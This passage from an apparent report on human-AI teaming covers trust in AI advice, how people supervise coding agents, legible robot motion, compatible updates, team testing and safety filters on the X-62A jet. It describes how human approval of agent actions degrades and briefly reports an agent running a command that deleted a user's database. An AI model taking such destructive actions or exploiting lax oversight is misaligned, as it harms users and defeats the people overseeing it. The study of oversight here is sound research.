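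Kong and colleagues used records from an earlier experiment to study how people behave. Participants answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both older models. The researchers analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. The machine's help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%.

People mostly gave the machine too little weight, the opposite of the mistake in the X-ray example. Kong and colleagues estimate $\hat\beta$ at 0.285. Someone with that level of trust treats advice that is right 95% of the time roughly as if it were right 70% of the time. At that level, double-counting would do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%, but the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The experiment is therefore evidence that people rely too little on the machine, and it provides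 little evidence about whether repeated advice harms people in practice. Overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It may be much higher where a person and a machine learned from the same cases or look at the same image.

People who worked with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. When the two disagreed, people went with GPT-4o 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the machine's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same sort of rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than real people. Unlike the rule, people could read the machine's answer and judge whether it made sense, which helped more when the machine was often wrong.

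### Supervising language-model agents

Reading a single answer is easier than keeping track of an agent that runs hundreds of commands. Berger and colleagues' results come mostly from systems that gave simple advice. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), by idw, lists how far those results apply to language models as an open question. Conversation could make feedback and explanations easier to provide, but the person may still not find out what went wrong.

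Usage records give some idea of how people's supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, and distinguishes approving an action in advance from interrupting the agent while it works. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions let the agent do everything without approval. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

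Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would be consistent with people learning where the agent needs help. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

The records fit other explanations too. Someone who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so a switch to automatic approval should increase interruptions even if the person has learned nothing about the agent. People who dislike the agent also stop using it, so those who reach hundreds of sessions are a more trusting group. Experienced users may give it harder tasks, and on harder tasks users interrupt more often and the agent asks more questions. To tell whether users' mental models had improved, we would need to know how often they interrupted harmful actions, how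 often they interrupted harmless ones, and how many harmful ones they let through.

Requiring people to approve every action doesn't ensure that they check what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful if they had been.

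Rare errors are hard to learn from. If one request in 500 is dangerous and a programmer answers 50 a day, the programmer sees a dangerous one about every ten working days, after approving hundreds that caused no trouble. In the inspection game, workers saw errors often enough to notice a pattern, and each error cost them only 16 cents. Reading a request may not be enough to catch the danger either, as when Alexey Grigorev let his agent run the command that deleted his database.

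In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking for approval of each action by default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automatic check now allows or blocks actions, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. Under the new default, users have to predict both what the agent will try and what the check will allow. They may also be less prepared for the few decisions left to them, because they will have reviewed fewer of the agent's ordinary actions.

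## Making the agent predictable and keeping it so after updates

People learn more quickly what a machine teammate will do if its designer chooses behaviour they can foresee or interpret. An update can undo some of that learning, so the designer of an agent that keeps adapting also has to decide when and how much it may change.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that two aims in designing robot motion can contradict each other. *Predictable* motion matches what an observer expects once they know the goal. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Someone who knows which cup it is going for will expect its hand to move straight there. But a straight movement reveals little at first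 to someone who doesn't know, because the hand would start out almost the same way for either cup.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses probability to distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. If $\xi$ is the robot's movement and $G$ its goal, predictable motion maximises $P(\xi \mid G)$ and legible motion maximises $P(G \mid \xi)$.

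People generally expect a robot to move efficiently, so the most predictable movement is the one with the lowest cost $C[\xi]$, for example the shortest. To plan legible movements, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, also need a model of the observer's belief. When the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, that belief is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-V_G(S)\bigr)}\; P(G).$$

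Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is the observer's belief before the robot moves. The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$, with a weight $f(t)$ that makes early moments count more:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

For example, suppose the cups are 10 centimetres apart and the hand starts 50 centimetres back from the point midway between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, the observer at first considers both cups equally likely, and each centimetre of movement carries a penalty of 1.

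| Path of the hand | Belief in the right cup, a quarter of the way forward | Halfway forward | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 58% | 73% | 50 cm |
| First 10 cm to the right | 93% | 96% | 54 cm |
| First 20 cm to the right | 99% | 99% | 64 cm |

On the straight path, the observer doesn't reach 93% until the hand is about three-quarters of the way there. A detour of less than 4 centimetres therefore saves them half the movement.

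The formula rates the third path highest, although this path is much longer than necessary. The formula penalizes the detour so far equally for every cup, so the penalty cancels out when it compares the cups. But a person who saw the hand swing 20 centimetres sideways might think the robot was reaching for something else or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a movement may depart from the expected one. In their tests with novice users, legibility improved within this limit, but movements beyond it confused people and left them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

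### How people respond to legible robots

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. In the test order, the two possible cups were close together and far from the robot. Each person worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, the last of which came from a planner that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

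People identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. But they didn't complete the order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. In an easier order with the cups further apart, legible motion had no advantage. People took by far the longest to interpret functional motion, but the researchers had deliberately used the least legible of several functional movements, so a typical one might be easier to interpret.

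The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more *predictable*, and some called the efficient motion inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people decided only after seeing the legible motion that they would have expected it. In a follow-up, 16 people thought about what movement they expected before watching videos of both, and about 70% of their choices favoured the efficient one. Designers who want to know whether people can predict a robot's motion should therefore ask them before it moves.

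Legible motion can also reveal whether a robot has understood its user. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot that infers a person's goal from their steering and helps them reach it. People correctly identified the goal the robot had inferred in 54 of 100 trials with ordinary assistance, 96 with moderately legible motion and 99 with highly legible motion. They also steered less with both kinds of legible motion, but highly legible motion didn't reduce steering significantly more than moderately legible motion. The paper concludes that maximum legibility isn't necessarily best for collaboration.

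A person walking towards a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on. If the robot drives straight, its motion is predictable and legible because anyone can tell that it is going to the far end, but the motion doesn't show which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth past a robot in a corridor 2 metres wide and rate its competence on a nine-point scale. The rating was 4.6 when the robot's motion signalled its destination, 5.1 when it signalled a passing side chosen at random, and 5.7 when it signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take.

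The last robot also got out of people's way, which may explain its higher rating better than its clear signals do. The robot that picked a side at random provides better evidence that signalling helps. People changed speed less abruptly around it than around a robot that gave no signal, though they didn't rate it as more competent. Participants reported no significant difference in how easily they could tell where the robots were going. In a second study, with 45 people, legible motion helped even distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

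### Acting as the person expects

*Explicable* behaviour extends the idea of predictable motion to whole tasks. The agent weighs its own reward against how closely its behaviour matches what the person expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for agents that work with people, bases the measure on the distance $\mathcal{D}$ between the agent's plan $\pi$ and the nearest plan in the set $\Pi_H$ that the person expects. A simple version is

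$$E(\pi) = -\min_{\pi' \in \Pi_H} \mathcal{D}(\pi, \pi'), \qquad \max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + \lambda\, E(\pi),$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the agent's expected reward and $\lambda$ sets how much it gives up to meet expectations.

Researchers don't use terms such as "predictable" and "explicable" consistently. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan predictable only if its first steps leave the observer with one likely continuation. If a robot can cross a room by several equally short routes, all of them are explicable, but nobody can say which one it will take. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that expectations are harder to model for tasks than for movements. A designer can usually assume that people expect a hand to take a short path, but people may have very different ideas about how to set a table, so a model of the average person's expectations may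 not help much with a particular teammate.

Meeting expectations can be dangerous if the person doesn't know about a hazard. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, give the example of a self-driving car that is joining a motorway. The passenger wants to save time and expects it to merge at once, which may require harsh acceleration or braking close to other cars. The car's own objective is to save energy, so by itself it would wait for a large gap. Their method, SEPS, looks for the behaviour closest to what the passenger expects among those that are safe and reasonably efficient:

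$$\max_\pi\; J_u(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi) \ge d_0, \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The first quantity, $J_u$, is the expected total of a reward $u$ for doing what the person expects. Designers can learn $u$ by showing people pairs of behaviours and asking which one they expected. The task reward $J_r$ must stay above a minimum $d_0$, and the safety cost $J_c$ must stay within its budget $d$. The minimum $d_0$ replaces the weight $\lambda$, which is hard to choose because it compares quantities on different scales. A designer can interpret $d_0$ directly as the lowest acceptable task performance.

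Training repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how small changes to the policy would affect $J_u$, $J_r$ and $J_c$.
2. Consider only changes within a set distance of the current policy, and make the one that should raise $J_u$ most while respecting both limits.
3. If the policy has broken a limit because the estimates were wrong, use the next change to reduce the violation.

As the third step implies, the policy can exceed its limits during training, even though the method aims to prevent this.

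In the first simulated test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or hitting vases. Hanni and colleagues assumed that the user worried about the vases but didn't know about the hazardous areas. Agents that were trained to meet the user's expectations but had no safety limit drove through those areas. The SEPS agent avoided them and kept further from the vases than its task required, yet earned almost as much task reward as an agent that ignored the user's expectations. The comparison shows that a safety limit is necessary, but it doesn't show that SEPS is the best way to enforce one.

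In the second test, every method had a safety limit. The user expected the agent to press two buttons on the way to the goal, but the task rewarded it for getting there efficiently. An agent that followed only the user's expectations pressed both buttons, and one that followed only the task pressed neither. In the example Hanni and colleagues show, the SEPS agent pressed one button. It was almost as efficient and safe as the agent that followed only the task.

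In another example, a robot arm helped set a table. The user expected it to put a cup near them, but the arm would have tipped over a glass that stood in the way. An earlier method picked up the glass, moved it and then delivered the cup. SEPS pushed the glass aside before delivering the cup, which took less effort.

In all three tests, Hanni and colleagues made up the user's expectations and didn't ask anyone whether the agent behaved as they expected. So the tests show that an agent can balance a known set of expectations against safety and efficiency, but not that people would find such an agent easier to work with. Explicable behaviour may also leave a mistaken belief in place. If the arm always moves the glass first without telling the user why, the user may never learn that the arm can't reach over a glass, and may rely on it to do so when the glass is too heavy to push. Telling the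 user about this limit would correct the belief.

### A teammate that people can reprogram

A person may also want to change how the agent works. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024), a person tried to pass onions across the counter to one of Carroll and colleagues' agents in Coordination Ring. The agent froze for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up passing and carried ingredients around the ring as the agent did, the team scored 40.

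The researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, built an Overcooked agent whose policy is a decision tree. The tree branches on yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent is holding an onion, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the probability of each action. The actions are whole jobs such as "get an onion", which keeps the tree small. After training, a pruning program removed conditions that could never affect the outcome. The tree for one test kitchen had only two leaves, and the tree for the other had three.

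Fifty people, ten in each condition, played four games in each of two kitchens. The conditions differed in what happened between games:

- People saw the tree and could edit its questions, actions and probabilities.
- The agent retrained for five minutes using the person's recent play, and people saw the new tree.
- People saw the tree, which never changed.
- People played with the same fixed tree but never saw it.
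- People played with a fixed neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

The two kitchens were Forced Coordination and Optional Collaboration. In Optional Collaboration, each cook could work alone, but soups that mixed ingredients from both sides earned more points.

In Forced Coordination, teams with the neural network reached significantly higher best scores than teams in any other condition, though several people who edited their tree beat every neural-network team in the third or fourth game. In Optional Collaboration, teams with the neural network or the editable tree did significantly better than teams in the other three conditions, with no significant difference between the two. Scores there rose over the four games for people who edited the tree and for those whose agent retrained itself.

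Seeing the tree without being able to change it made no measurable difference to the score. With ten people per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People may also have soon worked out what a tree with two or three leaves would do just by playing with it.

The trees were much weaker than the neural networks before people played with them. Paired with the simulated partners they had trained with, the trees scored 315 in Forced Coordination and 171 in Optional Collaboration, 22% and 42% below the networks' 403 and 295. Interpretability may not explain the whole gap, because the network trained with a varied pool of partners, whereas the tree learned together with a single other agent. Measuring the effect of interpretability alone would require training both types in the same way.

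Both types scored lower than a simple hand-written program for Optional Collaboration. Two copies of that program, which shared ingredients, scored 408, while two copies of a program that worked alone scored 306. Paleja and colleagues suggest that Fictitious Co-Play teaches an agent to work independently, because about a third of its training partners act at random and contribute little.

Editing also suits some people better than others. Participants who already knew about decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration, and participants rated the editor anywhere from good to very poor. But people who edit a tree themselves know exactly what has changed, which they rarely do when the developer updates the agent.

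### When a better version makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update *compatible* if the new version doesn't fail where people had learned to rely on the old one. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version $h_1$ got right that the new version $h_2$ also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}.$$

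Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, but both are right on only 70. Compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new one also gets right, is 70/80, or 0.875. People meet ten new errors in cases where they had learned to rely on the machine. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 68 cases, and compatibility would still be 0.85, the same as the new version's accuracy. A designer should therefore compare the compatibility score with the new version's accuracy.

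Such an update could cost a worker money in the assembly-line inspection game, where accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Suppose a worker has learned exactly when the old version fails. Update A is the one just described. Update B is right on only 82 objects but makes just two new errors.

| Version | Right answers | New errors | Compatibility | Earnings per 100 objects, old habits | Earnings once the worker has relearned |
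|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | – | – | $3.20 | – |
| Update A | 85 | 10 | 0.875 | $1.20 | $3.40 |
| Update B | 82 | 2 | 0.975 | $2.80 | $3.28 |

With update A, the worker loses $2.00 per 100 objects until they relearn the pattern, then gains only 20 cents per 100. If relearning takes 100 objects, they need another 1,000 to make up the loss. The worker also misses the 15 objects that only the new version gets right, because the worker still overrides it on those objects.

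On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods don't produce compatible updates. This makes sense, because ordinary training counts every error equally, whether or not it is new. Their solution adds a penalty for new errors. If $L(x, h_2)$ measures how wrong the new version is on case $x$, training can minimise

$$\sum_{x} L(x, h_2) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x:\; h_1 \text{ is right}} L(x, h_2).$$

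A mistake on a case the old version got right then counts $1 + \lambda$ times. If each error counts as 1 before the penalty, update A totals $15 + 10\lambda$ and update B totals $18 + 2\lambda$, so training selects B when $\lambda$ is above 0.375. In the experiments, this penalty produced updates that were more compatible and still accurate, and changing its weight let the researchers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

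The score suits a machine that gives advice, where each answer is right or wrong, but a teammate that acts can disrupt the team without making an error. For example, an update might teach the agent that used only the top pot in Asymmetric Advantages to use both. The agent would cook better, but its partner, accustomed to filling the bottom pot, might arrive with an onion and find that pot full. For such an agent, a designer could also measure how often the old and new policies choose the same action in situations the team often meets.

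### Adapting without becoming a stranger

An agent that learns from its partner during the work in effect updates constantly. If the pattern of errors in the inspection game had changed every 40 rounds, the worker who needed about 45 rounds to learn it would never have learned one pattern before the next began.

Freezing the agent between scheduled releases gives people time to learn how it behaves and keeps tests of each version valid until the next. A frozen agent can still adapt to its partner by following a fixed rule. TALENTS, for instance, switches between responses to different kinds of partner without further training. Its partner could learn that it goes clockwise when they do, and this would stay true however often they changed direction. But such an agent can't learn a response that its designers didn't prepare.

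Announcing each change lets the agent go on learning, but from a bare notice people learn only that some of what they know about the agent may be wrong, not which parts. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested more informative announcements. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, and corrected actions they disagreed with. A program then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. The experimenters warned participants that the new policy could be worse.

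One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and could reject the update. They saw either the grid they had just given feedback on, a random grid, or the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. The last kind of demonstration significantly improved people's judgement of whether an update had helped or harmed the agent. It was particularly useful when the agent had got worse, because people otherwise tended to assume their feedback had improved it.

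Solomon and colleagues used a scoring rule, which the participants also knew, to find the most revealing grid. A designer whose users have hidden objectives has no such rule, but could show users the situations where the two policies act most differently and let them judge which they prefer. But demonstrations take time, so they suit an agent updated weekly better than one that changes every few minutes.

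A third option is to limit the size of each change. SEPS already does this in training by keeping the average KL divergence between successive policies below a set value. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't ensure that a partner will recognise the agent, because an average can hide a reversal in a rare situation. Suppose a robot used to stop for people in a doorway 90% of the time and now stops only 10% of the time. The divergence in that situation is about 1.76. If doorways make up 0.5% of its work, they add less than 0.01 to the average, so the change could pass a limit of 0.01. A designer should therefore set separate, stricter limits for situations where people's safety depends on the agent's behaviour.

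Small changes also add up. If an agent passes rocks on the left 99% of the time and each update lowers this by 2 percentage points, no single update looks important, but after 25 of them its teammates can only guess which side it will choose. The designer can prevent this drift by measuring each change from the version people last had time to learn, instead of from the previous update. When the agent reaches the limit, the designer can hold it there until its teammates have seen what changed and had a chance to practise with the new version.

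## Testing the team before and during deployment

A test result applies to one version of an agent, working with one kind of person on one kind of job. When any of these changes, the designer has to test again, so the tests need to be practical to repeat. It makes sense to start with easy, harmless tests that use scripted partners with odd habits, then learned models that stand in for people, then deliberately awkward situations. Tests with real novices and experts come next, and supervised use on the job comes last.

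### Scripted partners and surrogates

A scripted partner follows a rule the designer wrote, such as "pick up only tomatoes" or "leave a plate on every counter". If the agent's score drops sharply, the designer knows which habit caused it and can run the same script against every later version. Yu and colleagues made sure their scripted partners behaved differently from the partners in the training pool, because otherwise the test would have measured only how well the agent remembered its training. But a script can't expose a problem with a habit nobody thought of, and most scripts don't adapt to the agent as a person would.

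Surrogates trained on recordings behave more like people, but an agent's score with them can still be a very poor predictor of its score with real partners. Yu and colleagues, for example, used clones that covered too little of human play to show how much people would prefer their agent.

Liang and colleagues, who developed GAMMA, warned of another problem: an agent trained with a surrogate can exploit a similar surrogate in the test. For example, Carroll and colleagues made their clones move at random after three steps in one place. An agent trained with such a clone can learn that a partner who blocks the way will soon move. This will also be true of a test clone with the same rule, even if the two clones learned from different recordings, but a real person who is standing still may be waiting for the agent to move.

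Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, probably saw a milder form of this. They measured each agent's average score with 20 simulated partners, half of them clones and half programs that plan ahead with human-like limitations. Agents trained with the same kind of mixture scored higher than agents trained only with clones, but the two kinds of agent did about equally well in tests of specific situations. Knott and colleagues think the higher score most likely came from the match between training and test partners.

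A designer can reduce the problem by building the test surrogates from different people's recordings and with a different method. It also helps to test a few agents with both surrogates and people and check whether the agents rank in the same order. Surrogates are still the best way to look for gross failures over thousands of games, because no human study can supply that many.

### Unit tests for awkward situations

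A good average score can hide complete failures in rare situations. Suppose one agent scores 200 in most games but 0 when its partner stops to answer the phone, which happens in 2% of games. Its average is 196, so it looks better than an agent that always scores 190. In a service with 10,000 games a day, it would fail in 200 of them.

To find such failures, Knott and colleagues borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific inputs for which they know the right output. Their tests put an agent into a particular moment of an Overcooked game and check whether it does the sensible thing within a time limit. They cover ten kinds of situation, in three groups:

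- Five concern the state of the kitchen. For instance, someone has left a finished soup on a counter, or the agent is holding an object it doesn't need.
- Three concern the partner's behaviour. If the partner is blocking the onion pile, for example, the agent should take an onion from a counter.
- Two should require memory. The partner has stopped moving or is moving at random, and the agent should notice and take over the partner's jobs.

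Knott and colleagues first listed situations that might cause trouble, then turned each into one or two concrete cases where the right action was obvious. To find more cases, they watched trained agents and played with them while deliberately behaving oddly. A learned agent's behaviour can depend on irrelevant details such as exactly where it is standing, so each test had several starting positions. They ran the tests 50 times and recorded how often the agents succeeded.

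No learned agent scored above 65%. Knott and colleagues also wrote a planning program by hand and used it to check that the tests were reasonable. It scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests. The program had almost no memory, so its score on the memory tests suggests that an agent can pass many of them without remembering anything.

Agents passed more of the tests when they began their practice games from situations in recorded human games. However, the average score didn't improve for agents trained with clones, and it fell for agents trained with planning programs. A designer who looked only at the average score would have rejected this change, even though it made the agents more robust.

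Knott and colleagues did not test situations in which the right action was unclear. If a pot needs an onion, the soup will soon need a dish, and the partner is empty-handed, either job may be right, depending on what the partner prefers. Coordination is hardest in these situations, so an agent could pass every test and still be a poor teammate. An automated search for the worst possible partner wouldn't fill the gap, because that partner would just block the serving counter. People therefore have to add tests as they find new failures.

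### Trials with novices and experts

Before writing the unit tests, Knott and colleagues tried to measure robustness with human partners, but people's play varied so much that they would have needed very large samples. For example, suppose one agent's true average score is 20 points higher than another's, and scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 60. A study would need about 140 people with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

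If everyone plays with both agents, the study may need far fewer people. With a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two scores, it needs about 43 people in total. But it has to account for order effects, because people get better at the game, get tired, and carry habits from one agent to the next. If everyone plays with agent A first, agent B benefits from their practice.

When each person plays with two agents, A and B, researchers usually have half the participants start with each agent to balance the effects of practice. This works only if practice with A raises scores with B as much as practice with B raises scores with A. Suppose both agents score 100 with newcomers, but people who have played with A score 130 with B, and people who have played with B score 110 with A. A then averages 105 and B averages 115, so B looks better even though the agents are equally good with newcomers.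 Researchers can check for this by comparing scores from only the first agent each person played with, but this requires a larger sample.

A study of a human-agent team should record at least these things:

- the team's result, along with the results of the person alone and the agent alone on the same task, so that the researchers can calculate synergy
- harmful events, counted separately from the score
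- near misses, under a definition written before the study, including each time someone takes over or jumps out of the way
- workload, both from a questionnaire and from how well people do a small second task, such as reacting to a light, since low ratings can mislead, as they did in Hanabi
- which agent people prefer to work with, and why
- how all of these change over several sessions, ideally on different days.

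The last item matters because a single session mostly measures first impressions, formed before a worker trusts the robot enough to reach in early. If the agent also changes between sessions, the researchers need to record which version each person used, or they can't tell whether the person's learning or the agent's caused an improvement.

Tests should report results for novices and experts separately, because an average over both groups could hide that an agent works well with one and badly with the other. Novices make slips and leave the task in unusual states. Experts, like the experienced Hanabi players, bring conventions that the agent may not share.

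### What 40 people without an incident can prove

Suppose 40 people each play 20 games. The study has 800 games, but it doesn't have 800 independent pieces of evidence, because one person's games resemble each other. If $N$ people each play $m$ games, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in scores comes from differences between people, the games are worth about

$$\frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent games. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the 800 games are worth about 119, and with $\rho$ at 1 they are worth only 40. Researchers who don't know $\rho$ can avoid overstating their evidence by reducing each person's games to one result and comparing people.

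The same applies to safety. If none of the 40 people has an incident, the zero-failure bound from the earlier discussion of safety filters gives, at 95% confidence,

$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072.$$

So up to about 7% of similar people could have an incident within 20 games. If 1,000 people then start using the agent, up to about 70 of them could have one, even though the study recorded none.

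Someone who treated all 800 games as independent would conclude that the risk is below 0.37% per game. That conclusion is reasonable if everyone is equally likely to have an incident in every game, but not if incidents come from a few people's habits, as in the example of the eight workers.

The bound is weaker still for smaller groups. If ten of the 40 participants are experts and none of them has an incident, the upper bound on the rate among experts is 26%. If one of the 40 participants has an incident, the bound for the whole group rises from 7% to 11%. Lowering it to 1% would require 299 participants without an incident. Few human studies are that large, so evidence about rare harm has to come partly from near misses and partly from use on the job, where someone must be ready to step in.

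### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has adapted a two-seat F-16, the X-62A VISTA, so that experimental software can fly it. Learned agents have controlled it since December 2022, with safety pilots aboard. The programme shows how supervised use can begin before anyone has proved an agent safe on its own.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019, and its agents taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In August 2020, one agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. But Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that those simulations had no rules to stop an agent from exceeding the aircraft's structural limits. A simulator win was therefore poor evidence that an agent was ready for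 a real aircraft. The developers added such rules shortly before live flights, which the school did not allow until the agents could routinely fly safely.

Aerospace America describes how test pilot students took agents through similar stages. The best agents moved from simple simulations to more realistic ones. In the last of these, the students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents went on to about half a dozen live flights. The crew took off manually, then chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and started the agent in the air.

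The first campaign had 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The agents flew a real aircraft within real airspace boundaries, but their opponents were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems, though some of the agents' behaviour differed from the simulations. One of the four developers was the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Rivera and colleagues had built their tank battle. Because the X-62A was available, DARPA skipped a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more.

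This was acceptable because the aircraft has a safety system that doesn't depend on the agents. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reports that the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that the engineers did not change this system when they added machine learning. He rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

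*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a related test with a wingman aircraft, lists further precautions. The safety trips confine each experiment to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle. The team plans every scenario and runs it in simulation before the flight, and a safety pilot watches throughout.

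The pilots can also take over on their own judgment. DARPA describes when they would do so only loosely, as "if anything went awry". That may be enough for test pilots who have trained for years to recognise trouble. A warehouse supervisor would need written criteria, such as a breach of a minimum distance, an unexplained movement or the loss of a sensor.

Engineers could change the agents quickly because the safety system stayed the same. In December 2022, they switched between agents in minutes, and one team could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. In 2023, the agents flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres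 and progressing to head-on engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch in the dogfights and that the agents broke none of the training rules that protect pilots. This record is limited evidence about the agents. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights with one unchanged agent, a clean record would support only the claim that safety pilots take over on fewer than about 13% of flights. The software kept changing, so each version had flown much less. Kohler's account also leaves out how often the automatic trips ended a test. The flights are better evidence for the arrangement as a whole, in which an unproven agent flies inside limits that it can't alter.

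The dogfights also show little about teamwork, because they test the agent as an opponent. The Air Force hasn't said who won, because the results are classified. DARPA's eventual aim is for a pilot to leave the dogfight to the agent and manage the wider battle. To study whether pilots would trust the agent with the dogfight, researchers flew test pilots in two-seat L-29 jets with sensors that measured their physical responses. DARPA's announcement gives no results from these flights.

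### Trying to break the limits

A safety system needs its own tests, preferably with someone who is trying to defeat it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this on the X-62A in September 2024. Their safety filter, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a level U-turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin $h$ the aircraft would have along the way. It then blends the pilot's command $u_{\text{pilot}}$ with the backup command $u_{\text{backup}}$:

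$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how late the filter intervenes. With $\beta$ at 1, the backup manoeuvre has 5% of the control when the margin is 3, 61% when it is 0.5, and all of it when the margin reaches zero. The pilot notices a gradual change and keeps some control until the margin reaches zero, whereas a safety trip takes over all at once.

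In 14 tests over five flights, pilots tried to exceed limits on g-force and altitude and to cross a boundary on the map. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and then dive out of that range. For g-force, the filter capped the pilot's command, but the aircraft still briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The filter's simplified model of the aircraft had predicted no overshoot. Designers who find an error like this can set the filter's limit slightly inside the true one.

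Because a human was flying, these tests don't show how the filter would perform with a learned agent, which might find a weakness the pilots missed. But other teams could copy the method. For example, before a robot works near people, a tester could spend a day trying to make it hit a dummy.

### The programme in 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that work on the X-62A had not yet covered real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air-to-air combat. The school began to address the first of these in April 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights.

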